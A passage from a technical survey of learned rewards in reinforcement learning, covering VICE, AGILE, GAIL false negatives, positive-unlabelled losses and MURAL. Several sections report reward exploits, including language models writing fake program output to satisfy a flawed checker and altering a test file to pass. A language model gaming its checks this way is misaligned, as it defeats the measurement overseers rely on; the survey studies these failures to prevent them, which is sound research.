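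The robot also learned to try again after a failed grasp or insertion, whereas the cloned policy often carried on as if it were holding the object. The penalty allowed this because VICE compares states with the end of a demonstration, and retrying leads to the same end by a different route.

The gains cannot all be attributed to VICE, because training also rewarded the policy for imitating the demonstrations, and the researchers did not test a frozen classifier on the robot. In simulation, the learned reward roughly matched the true reward, but imitation mattered more with the learned reward, probably because that reward was noisier.

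### From automatic negatives to human corrections

VICE then became a standard option in robot-learning software, though not the usual choice. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a software package that lets users choose between a hand-written reward, an ordinary success classifier and VICE. Its experiments used a hand-written reward for inserting a component into a circuit board, and ordinary classifiers for routing a cable and moving an object between bins. The robot succeeded in all 100 trials of each task, so at least on these tasks it was unnecessary to add visited states to the classifier's failures.

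*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced the successor, HIL-SERL, which relies more on people. An operator steers the robot to collect successes and failures for the classifier, then intervenes during training when the robot gets stuck or does something undesirable. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the designers correct the classifier's errors by adding examples. A person thus decides which states count as failures and does not have to label a new kind of success as one.

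### Judged outcomes in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on robots still trains on visited states, but labels each attempt only after checking whether it succeeded. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, kept the discriminator but added successful attempts to its positive examples and failed attempts to its negatives. The reward is the true outcome plus a bonus for states and actions that are more common in successes than in failures. They proved that if each action has a fixed result, a policy that maximises this reward also maximises the success rate.

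In a comparison resembling VICE, the researchers used successes from the robot's first attempts as fixed positive examples, labelled all later attempts negative and added the true outcome to the reward. Sorting attempts by outcome worked better than this when they fine-tuned policies that already succeeded sometimes. When they trained from scratch with 200 demonstrations, sorting by outcome did no better than GAIL, which labels every attempt negative. They suggest that a policy starting with no successes mostly fails, so GAIL's negative labels are nearly correct.

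The fine-tuning comparison changes two things at once, because sorting attempts removes successes from the negatives and adds new positives. In a separate test, Tsao and colleagues deliberately mixed successful attempts into the negatives, and the robot learned more slowly the more they added.

The drawback is that something must judge every attempt. In the experiments on a physical robot, a person did this. The policies exceeded 80% success on all three tasks, while training on the outcome alone failed to improve performance on two of them. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also updates its reward model on new attempts whose final outcome is known, and reports that success on physical robots rose by 20% to 26%.

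Other researchers try to automate the judgement with large pretrained models that look at camera images. The models' designers construct many of the negative examples in advance. The data for *RoboReward* (2026) combine real failures with successful runs that were paired with the wrong instruction or otherwise altered to count as failures. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained partly on mismatched images and instructions. With this model as the reward, success on four physical tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts.

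These models bring back the problem of the frozen classifier. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an off-the-shelf model often mistook failures for successes when a robot had to put a lid on a pot, and the resulting policy was much weaker than one trained on the true reward. Using demonstrations to adjust the model's prompt closed the gap. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), RoboReward had trouble telling near-successes from successes on a physical arm, so people had to keep intervening. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, training on RoboReward raised the success rate by 5.9 percentage points but also raised the rate of wrong-drawer openings by 11.6 points.

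On a second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues avoided this exploit by training a classifier on outcomes, with success labels from the simulator. The classifier gave wrong-drawer runs below-average scores, and training the policy on these scores raised its success rate without making those runs more common.

They also found a less laborious use for human judgement, which is checking a reward before training. A person labels between 120 and 512 runs of the starting policy, compared with the 5,040 runs in one training session. If runs with the wrong object score higher on average than the runs they would replace, training will probably make wrong-object runs more common. This prediction held in all nine of their studies. In one cube-stacking layout that the check had flagged, training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. Unlike VICE, the check requires designers to know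 which failure to look for.

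## BabyAI: measuring the harm of labelling successes as failures

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and VICE label every state the policy visits as a failure, so more of their labels are false negatives as the policy improves. These false negatives do limited damage while the discriminator cannot tell the policy's successes from the expert's. But the discriminator can lower its training loss by finding some irrelevant difference between them, and it can lower the loss further as the policy succeeds more often.

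Suppose the loss is GAIL's discriminator objective with the sign reversed, applied to whole episodes. A discriminator that detects only whether an episode succeeded has a loss of about 0.06 when 1% of the policy's episodes succeed, 0.34 when 10% do and 1.39 when all do. If it also learns an irrelevant habit of the expert, such as which way the expert turns at a wall, it can bring the loss close to zero by scoring the policy's successes as low as its failures.

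Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* and measured the harm in BabyAI. Two years earlier, researchers building a similar system had found that they could not use all visited states as negatives.

### AGILE: discarding the highest-scoring states

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) introduced AGILE, a method for training an agent to follow instructions, and tested it in GridLU, a 5 × 5 grid where the agent moves coloured blocks. A typical instruction is to put a red circle directly above a blue square. The discriminator receives an instruction and an image of the grid. Its positive examples are instructions paired with images of the finished arrangement, and its negatives come from states the policy visits. The policy receives a reward of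 1 when the discriminator's output is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

This threshold makes false negatives more harmful. A red circle can sit directly above a blue square in 20 positions on the grid. Suppose each position makes up 5% of the positive examples, but one of them makes up 15% of the states the policy visits. A discriminator that uses position gives that arrangement a score of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15), or 0.25, so the policy gets no reward for a correct result.

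To avoid labelling successes as failures, AGILE ranks the visited states by their current score, discards the top ones as probable successes and uses only the rest as negatives. When Bahdanau and colleagues kept the lowest-scoring 25%, the policy reached a 99.5% success rate, close to the 99.9% of the best agent they trained on the true reward. When they kept a larger share, the policy learned faster at first, but its performance deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps. In preliminary tests, using every visited state as a negative had clearly impaired the reward model.

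With too many visited states among the negatives, the reward model increasingly rewarded failures, while wrongly rejected successes always stayed below 3% of rewards. These are not the errors that the false-negative argument predicts. Contradictory labels may have damaged what the network had learned about the instructions, causing errors in both directions. If so, labelling successes as failures can create exploits as well as penalise competent behaviour.

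The remedy is also circular, because it uses the discriminator's scores to decide which states the discriminator should learn from, and exploits have high scores too. If 60% of the visited states show an exploit and the discriminator scores them above everything else, discarding the top 75% removes all of them from the negatives. VICE-RAQ instead asks a person about some of the high-scoring states.

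This did no visible harm in GridLU, where the reward model's accuracy peaked at 99.5%. But GridLU is a simple world, and the best performance required more than 100,000 success examples. Bahdanau and colleagues warned that discarding too many negatives could remove the most informative ones, and recommended tuning the discarded share for each task. Designers who have no true reward need another way to measure success before they can tune it.

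### Oracle filtering: removing only the real successes

Żołna and colleagues used a diagnostic they called oracle filtering to separate the effect of false negatives from other problems. They used the true reward to remove successful episodes from the discriminator's negative examples. The policy still trains on the discriminator's output and never receives the true reward.

The experiments used three BabyAI tasks in which the agent sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it. In GoToLocal, it must go to a named object, such as a yellow key. PickupLoc instructions also identify objects by their position relative to where the agent started. In PutNextLocal, the agent must put one object next to another. The discriminator classifies whole episodes because a picture of the final state doesn't always show which object the agent moved.

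The full sets of demonstrations (125,000 for GoToLocal, 354,000 for PickupLoc and 250,000 for PutNextLocal) were large enough for behavioural cloning to exceed 99% success. The researchers also tried smaller sets, and the table gives success rates with 1/64 of the demonstrations, averaged over three training runs. The last row shows their practical remedy, which doesn't need the true reward.

| Method | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
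|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| GAIL with oracle filtering | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong instructions and a detector of unfinished episodes | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

Filtering raised GAIL's success rate by 47 percentage points on GoToLocal, 38 on PickupLoc and 40 on PutNextLocal. Filtering changed only the discriminator's negatives, so these gains are strong evidence that false negatives caused most of GAIL's failures on GoToLocal and PickupLoc. On PutNextLocal, a third of episodes still failed after filtering, so GAIL had some other problem there too.

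The harm was much smaller with the full sets of demonstrations, where GAIL succeeded 98.7%, 98.2% and 94.9% of the time and filtering added only 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 points. This fits the argument about irrelevant differences, because a network can memorise 2,000 demonstrations more easily than 125,000.

The problem also affects agents that follow only one instruction. On a task that always asks the agent to go to a red ball, GAIL reached 78.5% with the smallest set of demonstrations and 99.7% with filtering.

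### Wrong instructions as a source of failures

The practical remedy, called fake conditioning, creates failures by changing the instruction. Suppose the agent receives the instruction "go to the yellow key" and does so. Labelling this episode a failure would be wrong. But if the designers replace the instruction with "go to the blue box", it is almost certainly a failure, so they can safely use it as a negative example. The positive examples are still demonstrations with their original instructions.

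This keeps the policy's episodes in the training data without penalising its successes. It also penalises exploits that score well under any instruction, because those movements appear among the negatives but not among the positives. The method is less effective against exploits that depend on the instruction. For example, an agent that stops just short of the yellow key produces a negative example for the blue box, which does not lower its score for the yellow key.

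A second classifier handles that case by learning to tell complete demonstrations from demonstrations cut short, both with their original instructions. The policy's reward is the average of the two classifiers' rewards. The second classifier also prevents a shortcut. A wrong instruction may name an object that isn't in the room, so the first classifier could recognise many negatives without using any information about what the agent did.

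With 1/64 of the demonstrations, wrong instructions alone gave success rates of 89.5% to 91.4% on the three tasks. Adding the detector of unfinished episodes raised these to between 96.5% and 98.9%. On PutNextLocal the combination did much better than oracle filtering, perhaps because wrong instructions also help the discriminator learn what the words mean.

These results also depended on letting the agent end an episode itself. All the methods, including GAIL, gave it a "done" action for this, which the researchers also added to the demonstrations. With an eighth of the demonstrations, removing this action from the practical remedy cut success from 99.7% to 63.8% on GoToLocal and from 99.6% to 15.9% on PutNextLocal.

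Fake conditioning needs a task with several possible goals. For the red-ball task, Żołna and colleagues trained the agent on the broader GoToLocal task and then gave it only the red-ball instruction. It succeeded 98.9% of the time with the smallest set of demonstrations. Designers cannot always find a suitable family of related goals. They can instead treat visited states as unlabelled, neither successes nor failures.

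### Leaving out the policy's own episodes

Żołna and colleagues also tested Expert FC, a classifier that never trained on the policy's behaviour. Its negatives were demonstrations paired with wrong instructions. This produced almost no false negatives, but nothing lowered the score of an exploit that the policy discovered.

On PutNextLocal, Expert FC reached 91.0% with the smallest set of demonstrations and 97.9% with an eighth of the full set, but only 53.1% with the full set. GAIL, despite its false negatives, reached 94.9% there. The researchers attributed the drop to the policy exploiting the classifier. One failed run out of three cannot explain it, because two perfect runs would bring the average to at least 66.7%. Still, the researchers inferred the exploitation from the success rates, and it is odd that it appeared only with the most data.

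They then penalised the policy's visited states by adding a discriminator that separates the policy's episodes from the demonstrations without seeing the instruction, much as GAIL does. With the full set of demonstrations, where the policy was apparently exploiting the reward, this raised success on PutNextLocal from 53.1% to 78.5%. With the smallest set, it lowered success from an already high 91.0% to 37.6%.

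The detector of unfinished episodes worked better. It raised the full-data result to 99.6%, although neither it nor Expert FC trains on the policy's behaviour. At least in this environment, a better description of failure could replace the penalty on visited states. The policy's episodes were still useful on PickupLoc. With the detector present in both cases, pairing those episodes with wrong instructions gave success rates about 3 points higher than pairing only demonstrations with wrong instructions.

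Reward models for robots now rely on data much like Expert FC's. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), they learn mostly from successful demonstrations and artificial negatives. The survey recommends more training on real failures, labelled by cause. It also reports that general vision-language models detect a dropped object far more often than an object in the wrong place, so they may miss an exploit that leaves an object neatly in the wrong place.

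### False negatives in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently measured how often automatic rewards reject good work, mainly in mathematics, where they can establish the correct answer. These false negatives come from ordinary errors in the reward or checker, not from a rule that labels all visited states as failures.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model for mathematics, rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of incorrect ones. A language model acting as a judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. Another model, which judged answers without a reference solution, rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A policy trained with a reward like that gets the least credit for its successes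 on the hardest problems.

Whether this matters for training depends on the kind of error. *TinyV* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that false negatives reduce how much a policy can learn at each step. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a perfect arithmetic checker and trained small language models against it. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the models stopped using the mark and ended up about as accurate as models trained with the perfect checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write fake program output with an arbitrary result. In the run that Gupta and Joshi cite, the model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with the perfect checker.

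This suggests that exploits are usually worse than false negatives, which is an argument for accepting some false negatives to suppress exploits. But the models could avoid the rejected formatting mark because it never changed. In adversarial imitation learning, the states the policy visits are labelled as negatives, so if the policy switches to another way of succeeding, those successes become negatives too.

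Fixing false negatives can also introduce exploits. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found that hand-written checkers rejected 14% of correct mathematical answers on average, and more when the answers came from stronger models. Adding a small language model to recheck rejected answers raised the policy's best average score from 55.0 to 57.3. After further training, the small model recovered 62% of the wrongly rejected answers in a fixed test, up from 49%. But the policy then learned to exploit it, and the best score was only 55.6.

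Some language-model methods change the labels instead. Cai and colleagues trained a critic that could label answers as ties, and after about 150 training steps it did so for around 70% of them. Accuracy on mathematics problems was 41.3% with the tie label and 38.6% without it, each ±1.9 points, so the evidence for a benefit is modest.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) kept the negative labels but limited the damage they could do. It multiplied the discriminator's score D by the result of an automatic check, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The discriminator trains only on answers that pass, with all of the policy's answers labelled negative. A correct answer with a D of 0.5 still earns more than a wrong answer that fails the check.

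They tested this on an arithmetic puzzle where the model could also pass by altering the test file. A tenth of the demonstrations altered it. If the policy altered the file in every answer, the best discriminator would score those answers at 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.09, so solving the puzzle would score much higher. In training, tampering became more common around step 30, then fell to a final rate of 1%, compared with over 96% when they trained on the check alone, even with a KL penalty. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

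Much of the improvement depended on the check. When Damani and colleagues used the discriminator alone to train a model to fix bugs, the model's accuracy did not improve. In story writing, where a language model's preference served as the check, a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Giving the discriminator summaries of plot, style and tone made training more stable.

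## Positive-unlabelled reward learning: treating visited states as a mixture of good and bad

Xu and Denil proposed a remedy for false negatives that also works when a task has a single goal. They treat the policy's visited states as unlabelled, an unknown mixture of successes and failures, and correct the classifier's loss for the expected share of successes.

Positive-unlabelled learning suits problems where some examples are known to be positive and the rest could be positive or negative. A hospital, for instance, knows which patients have been diagnosed with a disease, but its other patients include both people without it and undiagnosed cases. In reward learning, the demonstrations are the known positives.

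### The corrected loss

Let η (eta) be the share of successes among the visited states. As in GAIL, the classifier gives each state a score D between 0 and 1. A state labelled as a success costs −log D, and a state labelled as a failure costs −log(1 − D). If the designers could sort the visited states, they would minimise

η × [successes labelled as successes] + (1 − η) × [failures labelled as failures],

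where each bracket is an average cost. The demonstrations supply the first average. The second requires a set of failures, which nobody has identified. But the visited states consist of successes and failures in known proportions, so

[visited states labelled as failures] = η × [successes labelled as failures] + (1 − η) × [failures labelled as failures].

Rearranging gives the missing term:

(1 − η) × [failures labelled as failures] = [visited states labelled as failures] − η × [successes labelled as failures].

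If demonstrations stand in for the successes, everything on the right can be calculated without sorting the visited states. The corrected loss is therefore

η × [demonstrations labelled as successes] + [visited states labelled as failures] − η × [demonstrations labelled as failures].

This substitution assumes that the policy's successes look like the demonstrations.

Suppose the policy visits 100 states, of which 50 are successes, and η is correctly set to 0.5. GAIL labels all 100 as failures, which lowers the scores of the 50 successes. The oracle filtering used in BabyAI would remove those 50 from the negatives, but it needs the true reward. The corrected loss also labels all 100 as failures, then subtracts 50 times the average loss from labelling a demonstration as a failure.

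Suppose the classifier scores demonstrations and successes at 0.9 and failures at 0.1. Labelling a state as a failure then gives a loss of 2.30 if it is a success and 0.105 if it is a failure. For 100 visited states, half of them successes, the loss adds up to 120.4. Subtracting the same loss for 50 demonstrations, at 2.30 each, removes 115.1 and leaves 5.3, which is the loss from the 50 failures. This cancels the downward push on the successes, even though nobody has identified which states they are. An exploit that looks unlike the demonstrations is still penalised in full.

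### Why deep networks need a floor

The subtraction lets a flexible network lower the loss by memorising the demonstrations and scoring them close to 1, which can make the subtracted term arbitrarily large. The table compares two classifiers on the same 100 states. GAIL's loss here is the average cost of labelling demonstrations as successes plus the average cost of labelling visited states as failures.

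| | Detects success | Memorises demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Score of demonstrations | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score of the policy's successes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GAIL's loss | 1.31 | 0.21 |
| Estimated cost of failures | 0.05 | −1.05 |
| Corrected loss | 0.11 | −0.99 |

Both losses are lower for the classifier that memorises. But the true loss on failures cannot be negative, so an estimate of −1.05 is a sign that the network is memorising.

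Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, turned this warning into a fix, which Xu and Denil adopted. The estimate of the failures' cost gets a floor:

max(−β, [visited states labelled as failures] − η × [demonstrations labelled as failures]).

The tolerance β, which is zero or a small positive number, allows for noise in small training batches. When the estimate falls below −β, the algorithm reverses direction for that batch, lowering the scores of demonstrations and raising those of visited states. These reversed steps matter as much as the floor, because the floor alone would still favour the memorising classifier in the table. With β at zero, that classifier would have a loss of 0.05, slightly below the 0.11 of the classifier that detects success.

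Kiryo and colleagues showed the problem on images of handwritten digits, using a network with 500 times as many parameters as labelled examples. Without the floor, the loss on new images was at first lower than that of an ordinary classifier trained on labelled positives and negatives, but ended up higher. With the floor, it was the lowest of the three. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the floor to data in which one class is much rarer than the other.

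### Imitation with the corrected loss

Xu and Denil tested the method on three simulated tasks, with five training runs per task. In the walker task, a two-legged figure has to walk forward. In the other two, a robot arm has to lift a banana-shaped object or stack a red cube on a blue one. The classifier received only camera images, while the policy received exact measurements of the scene so that difficulty interpreting images would not limit its performance. A policy trained on the true reward supplied 50 demonstrations each for walker and lifting, and 200 for stacking.

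On walker, every method came close to the expert. On lifting, the corrected loss with a floor also came close to the expert. It learned much faster than GAIL, even though both methods used random changes to the images, and GAIL failed to learn without those changes. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The corrected version peaked far higher but did not reach the best possible performance.

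The researchers also tested the lifting classifiers on held-out demonstrations and failures. Both classified the failures correctly, but GAIL's discriminator rejected more and more of the held-out demonstrations as training went on, while the corrected one accepted all of them. The failures were a fixed set, however, so the test does not cover exploits that a policy develops against the classifier.

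The 2020 published version of the paper adds that performance on the two arm tasks eventually levelled off and declined. The correction delayed overfitting but did not eliminate it.

### Switching off an unreliable reward

Xu and Denil also used the corrected loss to protect an ordinary supervised reward, one that designers fit to states with known reward values. They trained a separate discriminator to recognise where the reward is reliable. Its positive examples are the states used to fit the reward, where designers can check that the predictions are accurate. The policy's visited states are the unlabelled data. The policy then receives

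r(s) if D(s) is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

This gate removes the learned reward on unfamiliar visited states. The reward must be non-negative so that zero is its lowest value. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, the gate keeps the original reward on familiar states, so the policy can still learn to prefer the better ones. But like any penalty on unfamiliar states, it discourages new, better solutions as well as exploits.

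For these experiments, the researchers recorded the true reward on 50 or 200 episodes per task, from policies that ranged from random to fully trained. Without the gate, the trained policies found several exploits:

- In lifting, the arm dropped the object and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, and the reward stayed high.
- In stacking, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.
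- In walker, the figure held a walking pose without moving.

The gated reward was low in all three situations. These are selected examples, and the paper does not report how often each exploit occurred.

Xu and Denil compared the gate with another form of pessimism, which trains several reward models and uses the lowest score. On walker, this method did better than a single reward model at first, but the policy soon deteriorated. They attribute the deterioration to none of the models being reliable on the states the policy had reached. All the versions with a gate performed well on this task.

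The lifting task separates the two kinds of error most clearly. Training the gate with every visited state as a negative made the reward much too low, while using no gate left it much too high. The resulting policies performed about equally badly, so on this task punishing competent behaviour did about as much harm as permitting exploits. The corrected gate gave the smallest reward errors, and its policies performed about as well as those trained on the true reward. On stacking, the gate that treated every visited state as a negative did comparably well early on and then deteriorated, while the corrected gate reached the best possible performance.

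In a final test on lifting, the researchers changed the irrelevant objects in the scene from 5-centimetre cubes to 4 × 4 × 8 centimetre blocks after collecting the reward data and demonstrations. A discriminator could now recognise every visited state by the blocks' shape. For both imitation and gating, the corrected methods still outperformed those with plain negatives, and the corrected gate stayed close to the best possible performance. This is good evidence that the method tolerates at least some harmless differences from the reference data.

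### The share of successes changes during training

The derivation requires the true value of η, which should rise as the policy improves. Xu and Denil kept η fixed throughout training and chose its value by trial and error.

Suppose η is fixed at 0.5, but only 10 of the 100 visited states are successes, as might happen early in training. Subtracting the loss for 50 demonstrations more than cancels the push on those 10 successes. The estimated loss for failures turns negative even if the classifier is accurate, and the reversed steps raise the scores of visited states, including any exploits. Later, when 90 of the 100 are successes, the subtraction covers only 50 of them. The other 40 still count as failures, so the classifier is again trained to penalise competent behaviour.

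On the lifting task, the imitation discriminator classified every trajectory as a failure when η was low and as a success when η was high. The best value for both imitation and gating was 0.5, at which the discriminator ended up classifying about half of the visited states as successes. The researchers took this as a correct estimate, but the loss itself pushes the discriminator towards that share, so the result is weak evidence of how many states really were successes.

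The values chosen for the other imitation tasks also suggest that η did not match the share of successes. It was 0.25 on walker, which every method nearly mastered, and 0.7 on stacking, the hardest task. If η were the share of successes, it should probably have been higher on walker than on stacking. It may have worked mainly as a general control on how strictly the discriminator separated the two sets of data.

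Kiryo and colleagues tested what happens when η is wrong by up to 20% of its true value. Setting it too low did more harm than setting it too high, and on some datasets a value slightly above the truth worked best. Their datasets had a constant share of positives, but in reinforcement learning that share can rise from almost zero to almost 100%, so a fixed η can be wrong by much more.

In their 2019 preprint, Xu and Denil suggested setting η by a schedule or a running estimate. Statistical methods can estimate the share of positives from positive and unlabelled data alone, but they have to rely on visited states resembling the demonstrations, so they would not count successes that the policy achieved in a new way.

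### Which visited states are the good ones?

Even the correct value of η gives only the number of successes. Xu and Denil acknowledge that the method relies on the classifier's tendency to score similar states alike to choose which states to treat as successes.

A formula for the best possible classifier makes the limitation clear. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*, derived one for image generators trained with the same corrected loss. Let q be a state's frequency in the demonstrations and p its frequency among the visited states. If the visited states really do contain a share η of states distributed like the demonstrations, the formula simplifies to

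D = η × q/p.

GAIL's best discriminator is q/(q + p). Both scores depend only on q/p and rise with it, so they rank states in the same order, and a state that never appears in the demonstrations still scores zero. If 30 of the policy's 50 successes use a grip that no demonstration shows, those 30 still count as failures.

With unlimited data and a perfect classifier, then, the correction would not help separate exploits from new solutions. It helps in practice because data is limited, and the correction makes the network less likely to memorise the demonstrations. The results of Guo and colleagues fit this explanation. They tested four kinds of image generator on five datasets, and adding the correction improved the standard measure of image quality in 19 of the 20 cases.

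The formula also shows that the reward gate can remove reward from a familiar state if the policy visits it often enough. Suppose lifted objects make up 10% of the states used to fit the reward, but 40% of the recorded experience of a policy that has learned to lift. With η at 0.5, the best classifier scores a lifted object at 0.5 × 10/40, or 0.125, and the gate removes its reward. The lifting policies performed well, so this can't have been a serious problem in the experiments. The method draws visited states from a store of old and new experience, which slows such changes in frequency.

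Examples of known failures would supply some of the missing information. Xu and Denil wrote a version of the loss that combines successes, failures and unlabelled states, but did not test it. Designers who already knew about the blocked-camera exploit could include it among the failures.

### Later tests of the correction

Stored data avoids the problem of a moving η because its share of successes is fixed. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) trained a reward on demonstrations and stored robot episodes, then trained a policy without new trials. About a quarter of the episodes in the robot-arm tasks were successful, but they set η to 0.5.

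The table gives mean returns on two of the four arm tasks. Each episode lasts 400 steps, and a policy earns one point for each step in which the task is solved. TRAIL is the method described earlier that stops a discriminator from using the opening frames of an episode.

| Reward | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Stored episodes as plain negatives | 173 | 232 |
| Corrected loss | 214 | 257 |
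| TRAIL | 224 | 178 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The corrected loss beat plain negatives on both tasks despite the inaccurate η. TRAIL did about as well on one task and much worse on the other. Each figure is an average of only three training runs.

Two independent tests of the correction in online imitation were less favourable. In one of them, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks and compared seven ways of restraining the discriminator. The positive-unlabelled loss performed worse than the others and was sensitive to how fast the discriminator learned. Standard techniques, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, often did as well as methods designed for adversarial imitation. The agents observed measurements such as joint positions instead of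 camera images, which contain more irrelevant details for a discriminator to memorise. The study therefore does not contradict the gains on lifting and stacking, but it shows that the correction does not generally improve on simpler safeguards.

The other test, in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023), mixed expert demonstrations with poor ones on three simulated locomotion tasks. The correction performed about as well as GAIL, or sometimes worse, because it still treats every demonstration as a success. The paper's own method treats the demonstrations, rather than the policy's visited states, as the unlabelled mixture, and it outperformed GAIL.

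### Current uses and alternatives

Much of the later work applies the correction to stored data and still requires designers to choose η. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) uses the correction only to find probable failures, then trains a second classifier on them. Its results changed little with η. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) uses the version with a floor for agents that learn to reach different goals. A comparison method in *SafeMIL* (2025) reverses the labels, so the labelled examples show unsafe behaviour and the unlabelled data mix safe and unsafe behaviour.

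Recent work on language models rates each answer individually instead of using a fixed share η. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026), a large model supplies a good answer to each prompt, and a small model's own answers are the unlabelled data. The small model rates its answers using the good one as a reference, and training then makes the higher-rated answers more likely. Because the ratings come from the model being trained, it could learn to exploit any flaw in them. A limit on how far the policy can drift from its starting point provides some protection.

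In robotics, *TAD* keeps the automatic negative labels but softens them. Its discriminator is trained to output 0.9 on the teacher's states and 0.1 on those of the policy being trained, instead of 1 and 0. For a state the teacher never visits, the optimal output is then 0.1, which gives a reward of about −2.2 instead of minus infinity. This limits the penalty on new solutions, but also on exploits, by the same amount.

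*PAKT* (2026) uses no unlabelled data. Before policy training, a person steers the robot and holds down a button whenever the task is in a successful state. This gives about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a computer memory module touching the wrong slot. *PAKT* trains a classifier on these images and then freezes it, so the classifier never learns to reject the policy's successes, but it also cannot learn from an exploit that appears only during policy training.

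## MURAL: a prior that keeps unvisited states worth exploring

A penalty on visited states can stop a policy from ever finding the goal. Early in training, VICE's success examples and the policy's visited states look so different that the classifier separates them almost perfectly. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a maze where the agent starts at the top left and the success examples lie at the bottom right. A fully trained classifier can give nearly every state in between a score close to zero, and the boundary where its score jumps to one can fall anywhere in the gap. The policy then gets about the same reward wherever it goes, so the reward doesn't guide it towards the goal.

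The usual remedies are to stop training early or to penalise large network weights. Both smooth the scores, but in the maze they created misleading peaks away from the goal. These peaks are typically on the wrong side of a wall, close to the goal in a straight line but far from it by any route through the maze. A policy that follows the scores to such a peak gets stuck there.

MURAL keeps VICE's success examples and automatic negatives, but its classifier uses conditional normalised maximum likelihood (CNML), which gives a state unlike anything in the data a score near 1/2.

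### Trying both labels

CNML scores a state s in three steps:

1. Add s to the data as a success, refit the classifier, and record the probability p₁ that it now gives to success at s.
2. Add s to the original data as a failure, refit, and record the probability p₀ that it now gives to failure at s.
3. Divide p₁ by p₁ + p₀.

If the data contain many failures like s, one extra success barely changes the fit, so p₁ is small, p₀ is close to 1, and the score is low. If the data contain nothing like s, the classifier can fit either label, so p₁ and p₀ are both close to 1 and the score is about 1/2.

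This rule minimises the worst-case regret, the largest loss relative to a learner given the true label in advance. An ordinary classifier that gives an untried state zero probability of success incurs an infinite loss if the state turns out to be a success.

### How the penalty becomes a bonus for novelty

The score has a simple formula when the classifier has a separate parameter for every state and so learns nothing about one state from another. Suppose the policy has visited a state n times and no success example shows it. Adding another failure makes all n + 1 records failures, so p₀ = 1. Adding a success makes one record in n + 1 a success, so p₁ = 1/(n + 1). The score is therefore

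[1/(n + 1)] / [1/(n + 1) + 1] = 1/(n + 2).

An unseen state scores 1/2, a state visited once scores 1/3, and a state visited nine times scores 1/11. An ordinary classifier fitted to the same records would score any state at zero after one visit.

If the state appears g times in the success examples, the formula becomes (g + 1)/(n + g + 2). This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every state's record.

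Each visit still lowers a state's score, as in VICE, but unseen states stay at 1/2, so they become more attractive relative to familiar ones. Li and colleagues prove that in this setting the penalty is a form of count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for going to states it has rarely visited.

In practice, n counts how often a state appears among the visited states sampled to fit the classifier, not how often it has been visited over all of training. MURAL fits its classifier to 2,048 states, half success examples and half visited states. A state that makes up 1% of the stored experience appears about ten times in the sample and scores about 1/12, however long training has lasted. As in VICE, the balanced sample also keeps the score of a single goal state from falling below 1/2.

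### How success examples give exploration a direction

Novelty alone would make every unseen state equally attractive. With a neural network, unseen states that resemble the success examples score higher.

Suppose a corridor has one visited state at position 0 and one success example at position 10. The table compares a classifier that has separate parameters with one whose score follows a logistic curve along the corridor. The curve's steepness is fixed at 0.5 per unit, so refitting can only move its midpoint.

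| Position | Separate parameters | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (visited) | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 10 (success example) | 0.67 | 0.65 |

With the logistic curve, the reward slopes up towards the goal before the agent has been anywhere near it.

This helps only if states that look alike to the classifier are also close in travel time. Li and colleagues removed that link by dividing a maze into 16 × 16 cells and scrambling their coordinates. MURAL still solved the scrambled maze in most runs by using novelty alone, although it learned less effectively than in the original maze, and VICE failed to solve it.

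### Making CNML affordable

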